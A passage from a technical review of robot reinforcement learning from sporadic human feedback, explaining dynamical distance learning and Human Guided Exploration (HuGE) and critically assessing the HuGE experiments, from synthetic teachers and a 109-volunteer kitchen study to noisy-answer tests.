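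An episode lasted 200 steps, and a question came every 10,000 steps, or about every 50 episodes. In the image version, the operator saw the final images of the last ten episodes next to the current goal and typed the number of the best one. The operator did this ten times in the first four hours of an eight-hour run and then gave no more feedback.

By the end of training, the hand could turn the valve about as accurately as one trained by SAC with a manually shaped reward. It also matched VICE, a method that learns to recognise success from example images. VICE needed 20 pictures of the finished task before training began, and someone had to arrange the scene to take them. With dynamical distance learning, a person picks a stored image with a key press and does not have to be in the room.

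In the simulated version of the task, Hartikainen and colleagues tested whether the chosen goals were enough without the learned distance. They kept the goals but replaced the distance with a penalty of 1 for every step until the agent reached the goal, and used hindsight relabelling. That agent learned from low-dimensional readings but not from images, while DDL learned from both. This is good evidence that the learned distance accounts for much of DDL's success when the agent has only images to learn from.

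The experiment provides little evidence about non-experts, because Hartikainen and colleagues do not describe the operator's background. The question was also easy, since the valve's angle is visible at a glance. Ten answers from one operator are too few to show how well DDL works when the operator makes mistakes.

### 100 choices against 750 comparisons

Hartikainen and colleagues also compared DDL with the clip-comparison method of Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots. For each of three running tasks, DDL received 100 choices and the older method received 750 comparisons. DDL needed only one choice for a fourth task, balancing a pole, because the pole starts in the position it should keep. DDL learned faster and finished with a higher score on every task except Hopper, the one-legged robot. However, the run on the four-legged Ant was unfinished when they submitted the paper.

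These numbers exaggerate the saving in human effort. A synthetic teacher answered all of DDL's questions instead of a person, and it picked, without error, the state in which the robot had moved furthest in the desired direction. Each choice also ranked one state above four others, so 100 choices contain the equivalent of 400 pairwise comparisons.

The learning algorithms also differed. DDL trained its policy with SAC, which reuses old experience, while the older method used an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience and typically needs more of it. To allow for this, Hartikainen and colleagues plotted the older method's final score after 20 million steps. Even so, the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from asking a different question and how much from a better learning algorithm.

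Another experiment suggests that running was a favourable test. With no teacher, the agent chose as its goal whichever state seemed furthest from the start. It still learned to run, though the direction varied between training runs. The teacher's 100 choices may therefore have contributed little more than a direction.

DDL plausibly still needs fewer answers when the task is to reach a particular state, because the person has to identify only that state and not a reward for every moment. Many tasks can't be defined by a final state, though. After a backflip, for example, a robot stands much as it did before, so a picture of the final state can't show whether it did the flip.

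### When nobody answers

DDL falls between learning a reward model from human answers and using the answers only for exploration. It does not train its distance network on human answers, so a biased person cannot distort the network's estimates directly. But DDL does train the policy to reach the state the person picks. After a bad choice, the agent practises reaching the wrong state until someone picks a better one, and if the last choice is bad, the finished policy aims for the wrong state.

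The agent also still maximises the output of a fitted network. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, counts temporal distance as a type of reward model, though it doesn't limit that term to networks fitted to human judgements. The distance network can be wrong even when the person makes no mistakes, and the agent may settle in a dead end that the network wrongly places close to the goal.

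When feedback is sporadic, the larger problem is that the goal stays fixed between answers. Suppose a person picks a state in the doorway to the second of the four rooms and then leaves for the day. The agent gets better at reaching the doorway, and its random steps take it a little way into the room. Even if it reaches the third room, its goal is still the doorway. The robot hand went four hours without an answer, but by then the operator had presumably already picked an image of a fully turned valve.

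Torne and colleagues measured this effect in the four rooms, using a synthetic teacher's choices directly as goals, as DDL does. Two of four runs failed when the teacher answered every 100 episodes, and three of four failed when it answered every 500. Four runs per setting is a small sample, but the failures are consistent with a goal that changes only when the teacher answers.

One way around the problem is to stop asking people to choose goals. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model on recorded human demonstrations to predict how many steps remain until a robot completes a written instruction. The reward for each action is the drop in the predicted number of steps. On real robots pushing blocks around a table, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from roughly 62% to 87%. One person looked after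 three or four robots at a time, mainly to put back fallen blocks and rearrange the blocks on the table. The robots no longer have to wait for people's answers, but the method requires a large collection of demonstrations.

Torne and colleagues still relied on a person's choices but changed what the system learns from them. When the operator of the robot hand picked one image out of eleven, the choice also implied that the other ten were worse. DDL keeps only the chosen image, so it cannot judge the next batch of states without a person. A network trained on such comparisons can score states that nobody has looked at, so the agent can move on to new goals while people are away. This approach also needed fewer labels in their tests.

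## How Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) works

In dynamical distance learning, the agent heads for the state that a person picked until the person picks another. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) instead trains a network, called the *goal selector*, on people's comparisons of pairs of visited states. The goal selector learns to estimate how far any state is from the goal. HuGE uses these estimates to choose a *breadcrumb state*, a visited state that the agent returns to before exploring at random. The policy learns by hindsight relabelling and imitation, as in GCSL.

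### One round of training

A round of training has eight steps:

1. The system draws a goal g from the goals that the agent should learn to reach. In the four rooms, this is a point in the top right room.
2. The goal selector estimates the distance from each visited state to g.
3. The system draws a breadcrumb state at random, favouring states with short estimated distances.
4. The agent begins at its usual starting position and follows its current policy towards the breadcrumb state.
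5. When it arrives or gets stuck, it takes random actions for a while.
6. The system relabels the trajectory with the states that the agent reached.
7. The policy trains to imitate the relabelled data.
8. If questions are due, people compare pairs of visited states and the goal selector trains on their answers.

The agent repeats steps 4 and 5 for several episodes before the system draws another breadcrumb state.

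Suppose the robot has explored only the bottom right room and the doorway on its left. People compare a state in the doorway with one just under the dividing wall, and most pick the doorway. The goal selector then estimates a shorter distance from the doorway to the target, so the system chooses it as a goal more often. The robot already has examples of how to reach the doorway. It walks there, and some of its random steps take it into the next room. Those new states become candidates for the next intermediate goal, and the robot works its way round to the target.

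After training, the agent receives the real goal instead of a breadcrumb state and no longer needs the goal selector. By then, it should have reached the target area many times, so the relabelled data contain examples of how to get there.

### Training the goal selector

In the experiments with people, the system requested 20 answers after every 50 episodes. For navigation and pushing tasks, annotators saw a simple drawing with the two states in red and blue and the goal in green. For the simulated kitchen, they saw two images of the scene. They could pick either state or click "I don't know" to skip the pair.

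Let d(s, g) be the estimated distance from state s to goal g. When a person picks state A over state B, the goal selector's loss is

−log [exp(−d(A, g)) / (exp(−d(A, g)) + exp(−d(B, g)))].

Training minimises the average of this loss over the collected answers. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person picks A, which training increases by shortening A's distance and lengthening B's.

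The minus signs matter because Torne and colleagues published formulas that contradict each other. Their loss gives closer states higher scores, but their sampling rule favours states with lower scores. Implementing both formulas as written would send the agent away from the goal. In an earlier master's thesis on the same method, Torne (2023) omitted the minus sign from the sampling formula, which makes the two formulas agree but contradicts the surrounding text. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a successor to HuGE called GEAR, removed the ambiguity by writing the score as a distance with an explicit minus sign in both formulas.

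Walls make these distances harder to learn. Two points on opposite sides of the wall between the right-hand rooms have nearly the same coordinates, but the robot has to walk through all four rooms to get from one to the other. A standard network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it blurs the difference. In some experiments, Torne and colleagues therefore added Fourier features, sine and cosine transformations of the coordinates that help the network represent abrupt changes in distance.

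### Drawing a breadcrumb state

The probability of drawing a visited state s is

p(s | g) = exp(−α d(s, g)) / Σ exp(−α d(s′, g)),

where the sum runs over all visited states s′. The *trust parameter* α controls how closely the system follows the goal selector. At α = 0 it ignores the estimates and draws every state with equal probability. As α increases, it draws the state with the shortest estimated distance more and more often.

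Suppose the agent has visited three states, with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. At α = 1, their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.553 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the estimates are in the right order, the system draws the best state about two times in three.

If the goal selector ranks the states in reverse order, the best state has an estimated distance of 3. Its probability falls to 9%, so the system needs about 11 draws on average to pick it. At α = 3, it needs about 425.

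| Trust parameter | Average draws to pick the best state, estimates correct | Average draws, estimates reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform sampling) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 425 |

Raising α from 1 to 3 therefore shortens the wait by less than half a draw when the estimates are right and lengthens it by more than 400 draws when they are wrong. In practice, the estimates would change as new answers arrived, so the wait would probably be shorter. But if no answers arrive, or the new ones repeat the mistake, a high α can keep the agent away from the best state for a very long time.

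This example makes a high α look worse than it is, because a real agent has visited far more than three states. Suppose one state has an estimated distance of 1 and a hundred others have a distance of 3. At α = 1, the system draws the best state only 7% of the time, because the others together outweigh it. At α = 3, it draws the best state 80% of the time. The best value of α therefore depends on how many poor candidates there are and how reliable the goal selector is.

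The choice between states also becomes less decisive when annotators disagree. At α = 1, the ratio of two states' chances of being drawn equals the ratio of the predicted shares of people who pick them. If 90% of people pick A over B, and the goal selector has learned this, the system draws A nine times as often as B. This doesn't protect against a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because the goal selector then learns a wide gap in favor of the worse state.

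### When to stop travelling and start exploring

The agent follows its policy until it reaches the breadcrumb state, hits the episode's time limit, or stops making progress. It then starts taking random actions.

Stopping promptly keeps bad examples out of the training data. Suppose a robot walks for 10 steps and then pushes against a wall for 40. Relabelling every pair of earlier and later states would produce 1,275 examples, and in 820 of them the action would be pushing against the wall. A policy that imitated them would learn to get stuck. HuGE therefore also deletes steps that leave the agent's observation unchanged. When Torne kept these steps in an experiment for the thesis, the agent in the four rooms took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

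When the state consists of coordinates, the system can easily detect arrival by checking whether the straight-line distance to the breadcrumb state is below a small threshold. It detects lack of progress in the same way, using the distance between the agent's latest states.

Camera images need a different test, because two pictures of almost the same scene can differ in many pixels. Torne and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether two images show nearby states. They took the training examples from the agent's own trajectories, treating images a few time steps apart as nearby and images many steps apart as distant. Nobody has to label these images, but some of the examples will be wrong. A robot that drives in a circle, for example, returns to the same place after many steps.

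The method failed when Torne removed the random actions in another thesis experiment, even with an exact distance function in place of the goal selector. The policy's own actions vary less and less as it learns to imitate its data, so without random actions the agent eventually stops reaching new states.

The right amount of random exploration depends on the task. Torne and colleagues allowed only a few random steps at a time when a real robot arm was drawing the letter U, because any wrong stroke stayed on the board and spoiled the rest of the attempt.

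### Training the policy

The policy's loss is

−E[log π(a | s, g′)],

where a is the action recorded in state s, g′ is the relabelled goal and E is the average over all the relabelled examples. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 25%, that example has a loss of 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. Neither the goal selector's estimates nor people's answers appear in this formula.

HuGE's policy does not receive the number of steps left as an input, unlike the GCSL policy that Ghosh and colleagues describe. It therefore cannot distinguish examples of a direct route from those of a detour to the same place, and learns to imitate both in proportion to how often each appears in the data.

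*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies another weakness of relabelled imitation, which is that it uses only positive examples. If the robot sets out for the doorway and ends up in a corner, the relabelled data show how to reach the corner, but not that the robot's actions were wrong for reaching the doorway. The paper proposes training on such failures as well. HuGE does not, so an agent that keeps missing a breadcrumb state has to find a better route through random actions or what it learns from other trips.

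### What happens when nobody answers

Only the last step of the loop needs people. If nobody answers, the goal selector keeps scoring states using what it learned from earlier answers, and the agent keeps travelling, exploring and training.

The agent can therefore explore places that nobody has judged yet. Suppose the last answers arrived when the robot was in the second room, and it has since wandered into the third. If the goal selector has correctly learned which direction leads to the target, it may rate the new states as closer to the target than any in the second room. The system then starts choosing breadcrumbs from the third room.

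If the estimates for the third room are too long, the system will mostly draw states from the rooms it already knows. It will still sometimes draw one from the third room, because the sampling rule never gives a visited state zero probability. Torne and colleagues tested this by freezing the goal selector partway through training in the four rooms. The agent still learned to reach the target, but the earlier they froze the selector, the more slowly it learned. If nobody has answered yet, the estimates come from an untrained network and carry no information about the goal.

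HuGE was fully asynchronous in only some experiments. In the navigation and pushing tasks, training paused for up to 30 seconds when questions were due. If no answer arrived in that time, the system skipped the whole batch and resumed training. For the kitchen task, which more than a hundred people helped to train, Torne and colleagues built a website that collected answers while a server ran the algorithm in parallel, so people could answer whenever they liked. In *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Torne says of the two processes that "you can just keep them turning at their own pace."

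### Starting from demonstrations

Learning from scratch can take too long on a real robot, so Torne and colleagues first gave theirs five demonstrations, which did not have to be optimal. The policy trains on them with relabelling and imitation, just as it later trains on the agent's own trajectories.

This prepares the policy but not the goal selector, which would still choose breadcrumb states almost arbitrarily. Torne and colleagues therefore also turn each demonstration into comparisons, assuming that later states are closer to the goal. A ten-step demonstration contains 11 states, which form 55 pairs. The system labels the later state in each pair as closer, so nobody has to answer any questions.

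These automatic labels can counteract answers from people who judge by straight-line distance. In the four rooms, a demonstration that goes through the doorway on the left teaches the goal selector that moving left brings the robot closer to the target, even though the straight-line distance increases. But if the demonstrator walks into a dead end and turns back, the labels wrongly mark every step into it as progress.

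### Why people's answers don't train the policy

Torne and colleagues argue that untrained people's comparisons are good enough to guide exploration but too unreliable to define success. An agent that maximises a reward model uses them for both. Torne says in the MIT EECS article that such an agent would take the reward function "too seriously".

Noisy answers can produce a goal selector that estimates short distances to the target in three places, only one of which is the target. If the agent treated these estimates as a reward, it could settle in one of the wrong places, because every small move away would lower its reward. HuGE instead draws breadcrumb states from all three places. The agent learns to reach each of them, and when someone later asks for the target, it can use the examples that ended there. The trips to the other two places take time, but they don't train the policy on anything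 false about how to reach the target.

Old data also remain useful when people's answers change. If moving left took the robot from (6, 1) to (5, 1), that move is a correct example of how to reach (5, 1), whatever anyone thought of that position. Ghosh and colleagues note that GCSL can reuse all its earlier trajectories for the same reason. But if an agent maximises a reward model, its past estimates of which actions were good may become outdated whenever the reward model changes.

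Torne and colleagues conclude that wrong or missing feedback slows exploration but that the policy still converges to the optimal solution. They argue convincingly that a wrong answer can't turn a correct example into a false one, but their argument is less conclusive about which examples the agent collects. People's answers affect where the agent goes, and the policy has no direct examples of routes to places the agent has never reached. Convergence therefore depends on the agent continuing to explore from useful states often enough. The sampling rule gives every visited state some chance, but in the three-state example that chance could be as low as one in 425.

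The separation also prevents people from teaching the agent *how* to do a task. Suppose annotators rate states lower when a robot hand has nearly dropped a pen. With a reward model, the policy could learn this preference. In HuGE, the preference only makes the agent less likely to explore from those states. If a clumsy movement still brings the pen to the right angle, the policy learns to imitate it like any other successful movement.

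### What a person must still provide

HuGE needs someone to specify a goal, but not to write a reward by hand. The policy takes the goal as an input, so the goal must have the same form as the agent's states, such as a position or a camera image. No final state can define a task like the backflip, so such tasks are as hard to express in HuGE as in dynamical distance learning.

Someone also has to provide a test of whether the agent reached the goal. In the four rooms, the agent starts about 1.6 units from the target and succeeds if it ends up within 0.05 units. In a block-stacking task, the test checks that three coloured blocks are in the right order and place. The policy's loss does not use this test, but it is needed to tell whether training worked. Torne and colleagues had no automatic test for the drawing robot, so two people rated its drawings from 0 to 10.

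HuGE also needs a way to return the agent to its starting position before each episode. A simulator can do this instantly, but a real robot needs extra equipment or a person's help. When Torne and colleagues trained a robot to pick up socks and put them down elsewhere, a mechanism pulled the socks back to the same corners after each attempt. For the drawing task, they scripted the arm to operate the board's built-in eraser.

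## What the HuGE experiments found

Torne and colleagues used a synthetic teacher for most of their experiments on HuGE. They used it to compare HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks and to study wrong, rare and missing answers. People answered the questions for three of the simulated tasks and for two tasks on a real robot arm. The largest human test had 109 volunteers and used a simulated kitchen.

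### Six tasks and a faultless teacher

The six simulated tasks were:

- *Four rooms*: the navigation task described earlier, with 50 steps per attempt.
- *Maze*: the robot finds its way to a target in a larger maze, with 250 steps.
- *Pusher*: a robot arm pushes a puck around two walls to a marked spot.
- *Kitchen*: a robot arm opens a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order.
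- *Block stacking*: a robot arm stacks a red, a green and a blue block in the right order, with ten steps that each grasp or drop something.
- *Bandu*: a robot arm builds a small castle from four differently shaped pieces.

Torne and colleagues wrote a reward function by hand for each task and used it to generate the synthetic teacher's answers. These functions contain a good deal of knowledge about the tasks. In the four rooms, the centres of neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 units apart, but the function puts the start about 1.6 units from the target. That is far more than the straight-line distance, so the function almost certainly measures along the route, which requires knowledge of the floor plan. For block stacking, the function scores only the red block until it is in place, then the green one, then the blue one, and subtracts a fixed penalty for each stage that remains.

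Someone still had to write these reward functions, even though HuGE's policy never maximised them. The comparison can therefore show which method makes the best use of a reward function, but not that HuGE saves the work of designing one.

Torne states in the thesis that the teacher also made no mistakes in this comparison. Human errors therefore can't explain why any method failed here, although Torne and colleagues motivate HuGE by arguing that such errors corrupt a learned reward.

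### Final distances

The table gives the average and standard deviation of the final distance to the goal over four runs of each method on each task. The reward-model agent follows the approach of Christiano and colleagues and uses PPO as its learning algorithm. The last column shows PPO trained on the dense, hand-written reward.

| Task | HuGE | Reward model | PPO, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
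| Four rooms | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.48 ± 0.39 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Maze | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 5.6 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Pusher | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.00 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 ± 0.21 | 3.43 ± 4.37 | 2.84 ± 2.72 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.1 | 6.6 ± 0.0 |
| Bandu | 0.36 ± 0.73 | 12.54 ± 0.01 | 12.75 ± 0.01 |

"Distance" here means the hand-written reward with its sign reversed, so on the multi-stage tasks it includes the penalties for unfinished stages. Only numbers in the same row are comparable. A perfect score on the pusher task is 0.05 rather than zero, because the formula sets a minimum of 0.05 for the distance between hand and puck.

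HuGE finished closest to the goal on every task except the maze, where PPO did slightly better. On Bandu, its average distance from the goal was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Those figures could come from three runs that completed the castle, at a distance of 0, and one that fell short, at 1.44.

### Which failures point to the learned reward

PPO with the dense reward serves as a control for the reward-model agent. If PPO succeeds with the hand-written reward but fails with a reward model fitted to answers generated from it, the reward model is the likely cause. If it fails with both, the reward model may still be good.

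The maze is the best evidence against the learned reward. PPO reached the goal with the hand-written reward but ended 18.5 units away with the learned one. An agent trained on a sparse reward learned almost nothing and ended 30.4 units away, so the learned reward took PPO only part of the way. The pattern was the same on a smaller scale in the four rooms, where the agent trained on the learned reward ended about one room short on average.

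Even in the maze, the agents differed in more than their reward. Torne and colleagues gave PPO a policy network with four layers of 300 to 600 units, while the reward-model agent had two layers of 256 and 64 units. The reward model also did not receive the goal as an input. That makes no difference in the maze, where the goal is fixed, but in the four rooms the target's position varies within the last room. Without that position, the reward model will lead the agent to the wrong part of the room, which could explain some of the gap.

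Torne suggests in the thesis that PPO struggled with the fitted reward because the reward kept changing as new answers came in. Every answer was correct, so this weakness of reward modelling is different from giving too much weight to people's mistakes.

On block stacking, PPO failed even with the hand-written reward. It ended 6.6 units from the goal, compared with 6.5 for the reward-model agent and 6.7 for PPO with a sparse reward. The Bandu results are similar. HuGE's lead looks largest on these two tasks, but they provide no evidence that the reward-model agent failed because its reward was learned.

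PPO may have had too little training on block stacking. It learns only from fresh experience, and Torne and colleagues list a buffer of 8,192 steps for it, while their block-stacking plots end at about 90,000 steps. If PPO updated its policy each time the buffer filled, it had about 11 rounds of updates, compared with about 240 in the maze. HuGE can train on old trajectories repeatedly, which helps when experience is hard to collect, but that advantage has little to do with human feedback.

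The reward in the pusher task adds the distance from hand to puck to the distance from puck to goal, but has no term for the walls. All four PPO runs ended 0.27 units away, with almost no variation, which is consistent with the arm pushing the puck against the same wall each time. A flawless reward model would have reproduced this fault, and the reward-model agent did end in nearly the same place. HuGE got to 0.11 with a teacher that answered from the same formula. The misleading reward apparently did less harm when the system used it to choose where to explore from than when the agent maximised it.

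In the kitchen, both PPO agents varied so much between runs that four runs can't separate them.

Torne and colleagues did no reward engineering for either method. They attribute PPO's poor results to this and conclude that HuGE is more robust to simple rewards. The table supports this conclusion better than it supports the claim that learned rewards mislead agents, which only the two navigation tasks address directly.

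### How much the guidance contributed

Comparing HuGE with GCSL best isolates the effect of HuGE's exploration, because both methods train the policy by relabelling and imitation, with the same network and settings. GCSL ended 1.15 units from the goal in the four rooms, 29.6 in the maze and 11.72 in the kitchen, so relabelling alone was not enough to reach it. On block stacking, GCSL did better, at 4.1, than any method that maximised a reward.

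HuGE extends GCSL by having the agent return to a visited state before exploring and by using the teacher's answers to help choose that state. Measuring the value of the answers requires a comparison with an agent that also returns and explores but picks its states without a teacher. Torne and colleagues ran such an agent only in the four rooms, where it returned to the least visited places. It ended 0.13 ± 0.18 units from the goal, compared with 0.02 for HuGE. Success required ending within 0.05 units, so some of its runs probably succeeded.

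The four rooms are easy to explore without guidance because they form a single path, so an agent that keeps moving to new places will end up in the target room. The nine-room floor described earlier is a harder test of direction because the agent can leave the middle room in several directions. There the guided agent headed for the target room and reached it much sooner than the novelty-seeking agent. Torne and colleagues present this result as a series of maps showing the agent's trajectories. They do not count steps or repeated runs, so the maps illustrate the benefit of guidance without measuring its size.

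Guidance probably matters most in the kitchen and block tasks, where most arrangements of the objects are useless. No novelty-seeking agent attempted those tasks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Torne and colleagues also replaced the goal selector with the exact distance function and always sent the agent to the closest visited state. This "oracle" should be an upper limit on what a goal selector can achieve. HuGE roughly matched it and had a better (lower) average on three tasks: 0.67 against 1.06 in the kitchen, 0.0 against 0.1 on block stacking, and 0.36 against 1.00 on Bandu. Four runs are too few to be sure these differences are real. If they are, it may be because HuGE sometimes explores from a state that isn't the closest, which helps when the hand-written distance is crude.

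### 109 volunteers in a simulated kitchen

For the crowd study, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 unpaid volunteers from among their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers lived in 13 countries, with 72% in the United States or Spain, and nearly three quarters were under 35. At least 70 had a college or graduate degree. The exact number is unclear because the answers about education add up to 119, so some people must have given more than one.

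The paper calls these people "arbitrarily selected" non-experts. Although they were not hired specialists, they were not a random sample, and researchers' acquaintances may include other researchers. The published tables cover residence, nationality, gender, age, ethnicity and education, but not experience with robots.

Volunteers could take part on a phone or a computer. The instructions listed the three things the robot had to open and included a video of a successful attempt and some worked examples. Each person then saw 30 pairs of images and could stop at any time. Thirty answers took less than two minutes on average, or about four seconds each. In total, volunteers gave 2,678 answers, about 25 per person, in less than four hours of total human time. According to Torne's thesis, the experiment ran for 12 hours.

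The agent learned better from the crowd than from the synthetic teacher. Torne and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' answers contained more information than the simple reward function the synthetic teacher used. This is plausible because, until the sliding cabinet is open, the function depends only on that cabinet and the arm's distance from it, so the synthetic teacher gives no credit for an open microwave. A volunteer who saw an open microwave in one picture and a closed one in the other would probably have preferred the first.

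Torne and colleagues also trained the agent with 1,670 answers from four people, and the crowd did better than this group too. (The thesis describes what seems to be the same run, but reports 1,600 answers from six people.) They conclude only that a wider variety of annotators does not harm performance. But the crowd gave 60% more answers, so the result can't show that variety helped. A fair test would give both groups the same number of questions and repeat the training several times.

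The crowd's agent, the small group's agent and the synthetic teacher's agent all started with five demonstrations, according to the legend of Torne and colleagues' learning curves, so none of them learned from human answers alone. HuGE automatically turns pairs of states from a demonstration into comparisons. A full 100-step kitchen demonstration contains 5,050 pairs, so five demonstrations can supply about 25,000 comparisons, more than nine times as many as the crowd did.

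All three agents had the demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't explain why the crowd's agent beat the other two. But they make it harder to tell how much that agent needed people's answers. Imitation alone was not enough in the kitchen, where imitating five demonstrations left the arm 11.38 units from the goal. The experiments lacked a control agent that trains its goal selector on the demonstrations and then explores without further answers.

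Torne and colleagues also did not report how often the volunteers were wrong. Over a hundred people with a minute's instruction gave useful answers to an easy question about pictures, but the study doesn't show how HuGE performs when many of the answers are wrong.

### Human answers without demonstrations

In two smaller human tests, the agent started from scratch and learned to reach the goal. Two people gave 660 answers in the four rooms task, and four people gave 2,780 in the pusher task. Neither the paper nor the thesis describes these annotators' backgrounds.

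The four-rooms test included the only direct comparison of HuGE and reward modelling that used answers from people. Torne trained a reward-model agent with the same number of human answers as HuGE, and it failed. But the plot for this test ends at about 140,000 steps, while the plots for the synthetic comparison in the same rooms continue to 500,000. The result is therefore good evidence that HuGE learned faster from 660 answers, but weaker evidence that the reward-model agent would never have succeeded with more training.

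### Two tasks on a real robot

Torne and colleagues used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, for the sock and drawing tasks. The policy and the goal selector took 64-by-64-pixel images as input. In simulation, HuGE also learned the four-rooms and block-stacking tasks from images.

| | Pick and place | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | About 130 | 150 |
| Annotators | One | One |
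| Training time | 20 hours in the main text, about 30 in the appendix | About 6 hours |
| Demonstrations | Five | Five |

People gave between four and seven answers an hour for the sock task and 25 an hour for the drawing task, few enough to count as sporadic. The robot still improved, and photographs from Torne and colleagues show the socks reaching their places after 10,000 training steps and a recognisable U after 4,000.

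Here too, the robot relied heavily on the demonstrations. Each drawing took 12 steps with five possible actions at each step, which gives about 244 million possible sequences. Torne and colleagues write that only one solution was optimal. A robot starting with random strokes would have had almost no chance of drawing a U. If the five demonstrations lasted the full 12 steps, they also supplied 390 automatic comparisons, more than twice as many as the annotator did.

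Torne and colleagues report real-robot results only for HuGE, with no comparison to other methods such as plain imitation of the five demonstrations. The experiments therefore show that training with HuGE is feasible in about a day of robot time, but they don't show how much the human answers helped.

Popular accounts have confused these experiments with the crowd study. An MIT News article about HuGE reports that HuGE learned faster than other methods in real-world experiments and that data from the 109 volunteers trained the real robot arms, but the volunteers answered questions only about the simulated kitchen. The paper adds to the confusion. The caption of its opening illustration describes "multiple non-expert humans" training robots in the real world, while the appendix lists one annotator for each task without identifying the annotators.

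### Wrong and vague answers

Torne and colleagues studied imperfect feedback in the four rooms, where they could control the synthetic teacher's errors. They added random noise to the distances the teacher compared, at levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The agent learned to reach the target at every level but took longer as the noise increased.

These levels are easier to interpret as error rates. Suppose that the noise level is a standard deviation, that each distance gets its own draw, and that the teacher compares the centres of two neighbouring rooms, which are 0.5 units apart:

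| Noise level | How often the teacher picks the wrong room |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost never |
| 0.1 | About 1 time in 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 1 | 36% |

The two lowest levels therefore hardly test HuGE, since the teacher still knows which room is closer. The highest level is a severe test. It produced the goal selector described earlier, which estimated short distances in three separate places, but the agent still learned to reach the target.

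Torne and colleagues claim that a reward-maximising agent would have got stuck. They support this with a diagram and an argument, but report no run of such an agent on these noisy answers. The experiment shows that HuGE can tolerate very noisy answers in the four rooms, but it doesn't compare HuGE with reward modelling under the same noise.

Random errors also leave most labels correct. Torne's thesis reports that the agent could still reach the goal in a run with adversarial labels, which are meant to mislead it.

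In another test, the teacher said "I don't know" unless one state was closer to the goal than the other by at least a set amount. At a threshold of 0.5, the teacher could do little more than tell one room from the next. Learning slowed clearly as the threshold rose, but even these coarse answers gave the agent some useful direction. This matters because human annotators can easily see that a door is open but may not notice that it has opened another centimetre.

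### Rare answers and early silence

Torne and colleagues had the teacher in the four rooms answer after every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. When the teacher answered more often, the agent needed fewer steps but more answers in total. They recommend asking rarely in simulation, where more practice is easy to get, and often on a real robot, where practice is usually the limiting factor.

The experiments also varied the number of answers in each batch. The agent took about the same number of steps with 5, 20 or 100 answers per batch, but did much worse with only one. The human experiments in simulation used batches of 20, so they may have collected up to four times as many answers as necessary, at least in the four rooms. The kitchen might need more answers per batch, because a goal selector has more to learn there.

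In the freezing test described earlier, the agent succeeded even if the goal selector stopped training when the agent had reached only the second room. Torne and colleagues credit the random exploration, the small chance of drawing a state near the goal, and the way the policy learns. The layout must have helped too, because there is a single path through the rooms, so an agent that explores at random from the edge of what it knows has only one way to go. On a floor with many branches, a goal selector that stopped learning early could send the agent down the wrong branch for a long time. The synthetic teacher's answers before the stop were correct, so this experiment tests missing feedback but not wrong feedback.

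### Fewer answers than choosing goals directly

The last test concerns HuGE's main change from DDL, which is to train a goal selector instead of sending the agent to the state a person picked. In the four rooms, the goal selector reduced the number of answers needed by 40% when the teacher answered every 15 or 100 episodes, and by 59% when the teacher answered every 500. Torne and colleagues report an average reduction of 50% on their project page, although the three figures average 46%.

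The 40% at the shortest interval is the most reliable figure, because at least half of the runs without a goal selector failed at the longer intervals. A failed run has no final count of answers, and Torne and colleagues don't explain how they treated the failures. If they left them out, the 59% comes from comparing HuGE with the only run without a goal selector that succeeded at 500 episodes.

The failures are better evidence for the goal selector than the percentages are, because sporadic feedback from people is likely to have long gaps.

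### Demonstrations as a head start

Torne and colleagues also tested five demonstrations on all six simulated tasks. They call these "noisy" in the main text and "expert" in the appendix, so it is unclear how skilled a demonstrator HuGE needs. On block stacking, imitation alone ended 1.91 units from the goal, and adding HuGE reduced the distance to 0.01. In the four-rooms task, imitation failed with two, five and ten demonstrations, and HuGE corrected the remaining errors in fairly few steps.

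Demonstrations made HuGE faster but not always more accurate. On Bandu, it ended 1.87 units from the goal with demonstrations and 0.36 without them. The published results with demonstrations for the maze and the kitchen are both 0.87 ± 1.02, which suggests a copying error.

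## Whether wrong feedback can harm a policy that never optimises it

Torne and colleagues claim that when feedback is wrong or missing, HuGE explores less effectively but its policy learning is "still convergent to the optimal solution". If so, untrained people can slow training but cannot make the final policy worse.

The argument for the claim, which is not a proof, is that every visited state keeps some chance of becoming a breadcrumb and that the policy's imitation loss contains no human labels.

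In practice, though, a useful state's chance of being drawn may fall to zero. Torne and colleagues list a rollout buffer size of 1,000 for HuGE. If this means that HuGE keeps only the latest 1,000 trajectories, a state that the agent reached once and never revisited will eventually leave the buffer, along with the examples of how to reach it.

A deeper problem with the claim about the loss is that people's answers influence the mix of examples, which can be misleading even when every example is true.

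### Averaging, then improving

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) analyses the family of relabelling methods that includes GCSL. It shows that one round of relabelled imitation is equivalent to two steps, even with unlimited data and a policy that fits the data perfectly.

The *averaging step* merges the agent's policies for different goals into one policy that ignores the goal:

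β(a | s) = Σ p(g | s) β(a | s, g).

Here β(a | s, g) is the policy that collected the data, and p(g | s) is how often the agent was heading for goal g when it was in state s. The sum runs over all goals.

The *improvement step* turns this average back into a policy for each goal:

π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) β(a | s).

Q(s, a, g) measures how likely the agent is to reach g after taking action a in state s, with later arrivals counting for less. Actions that often led to g become more probable.

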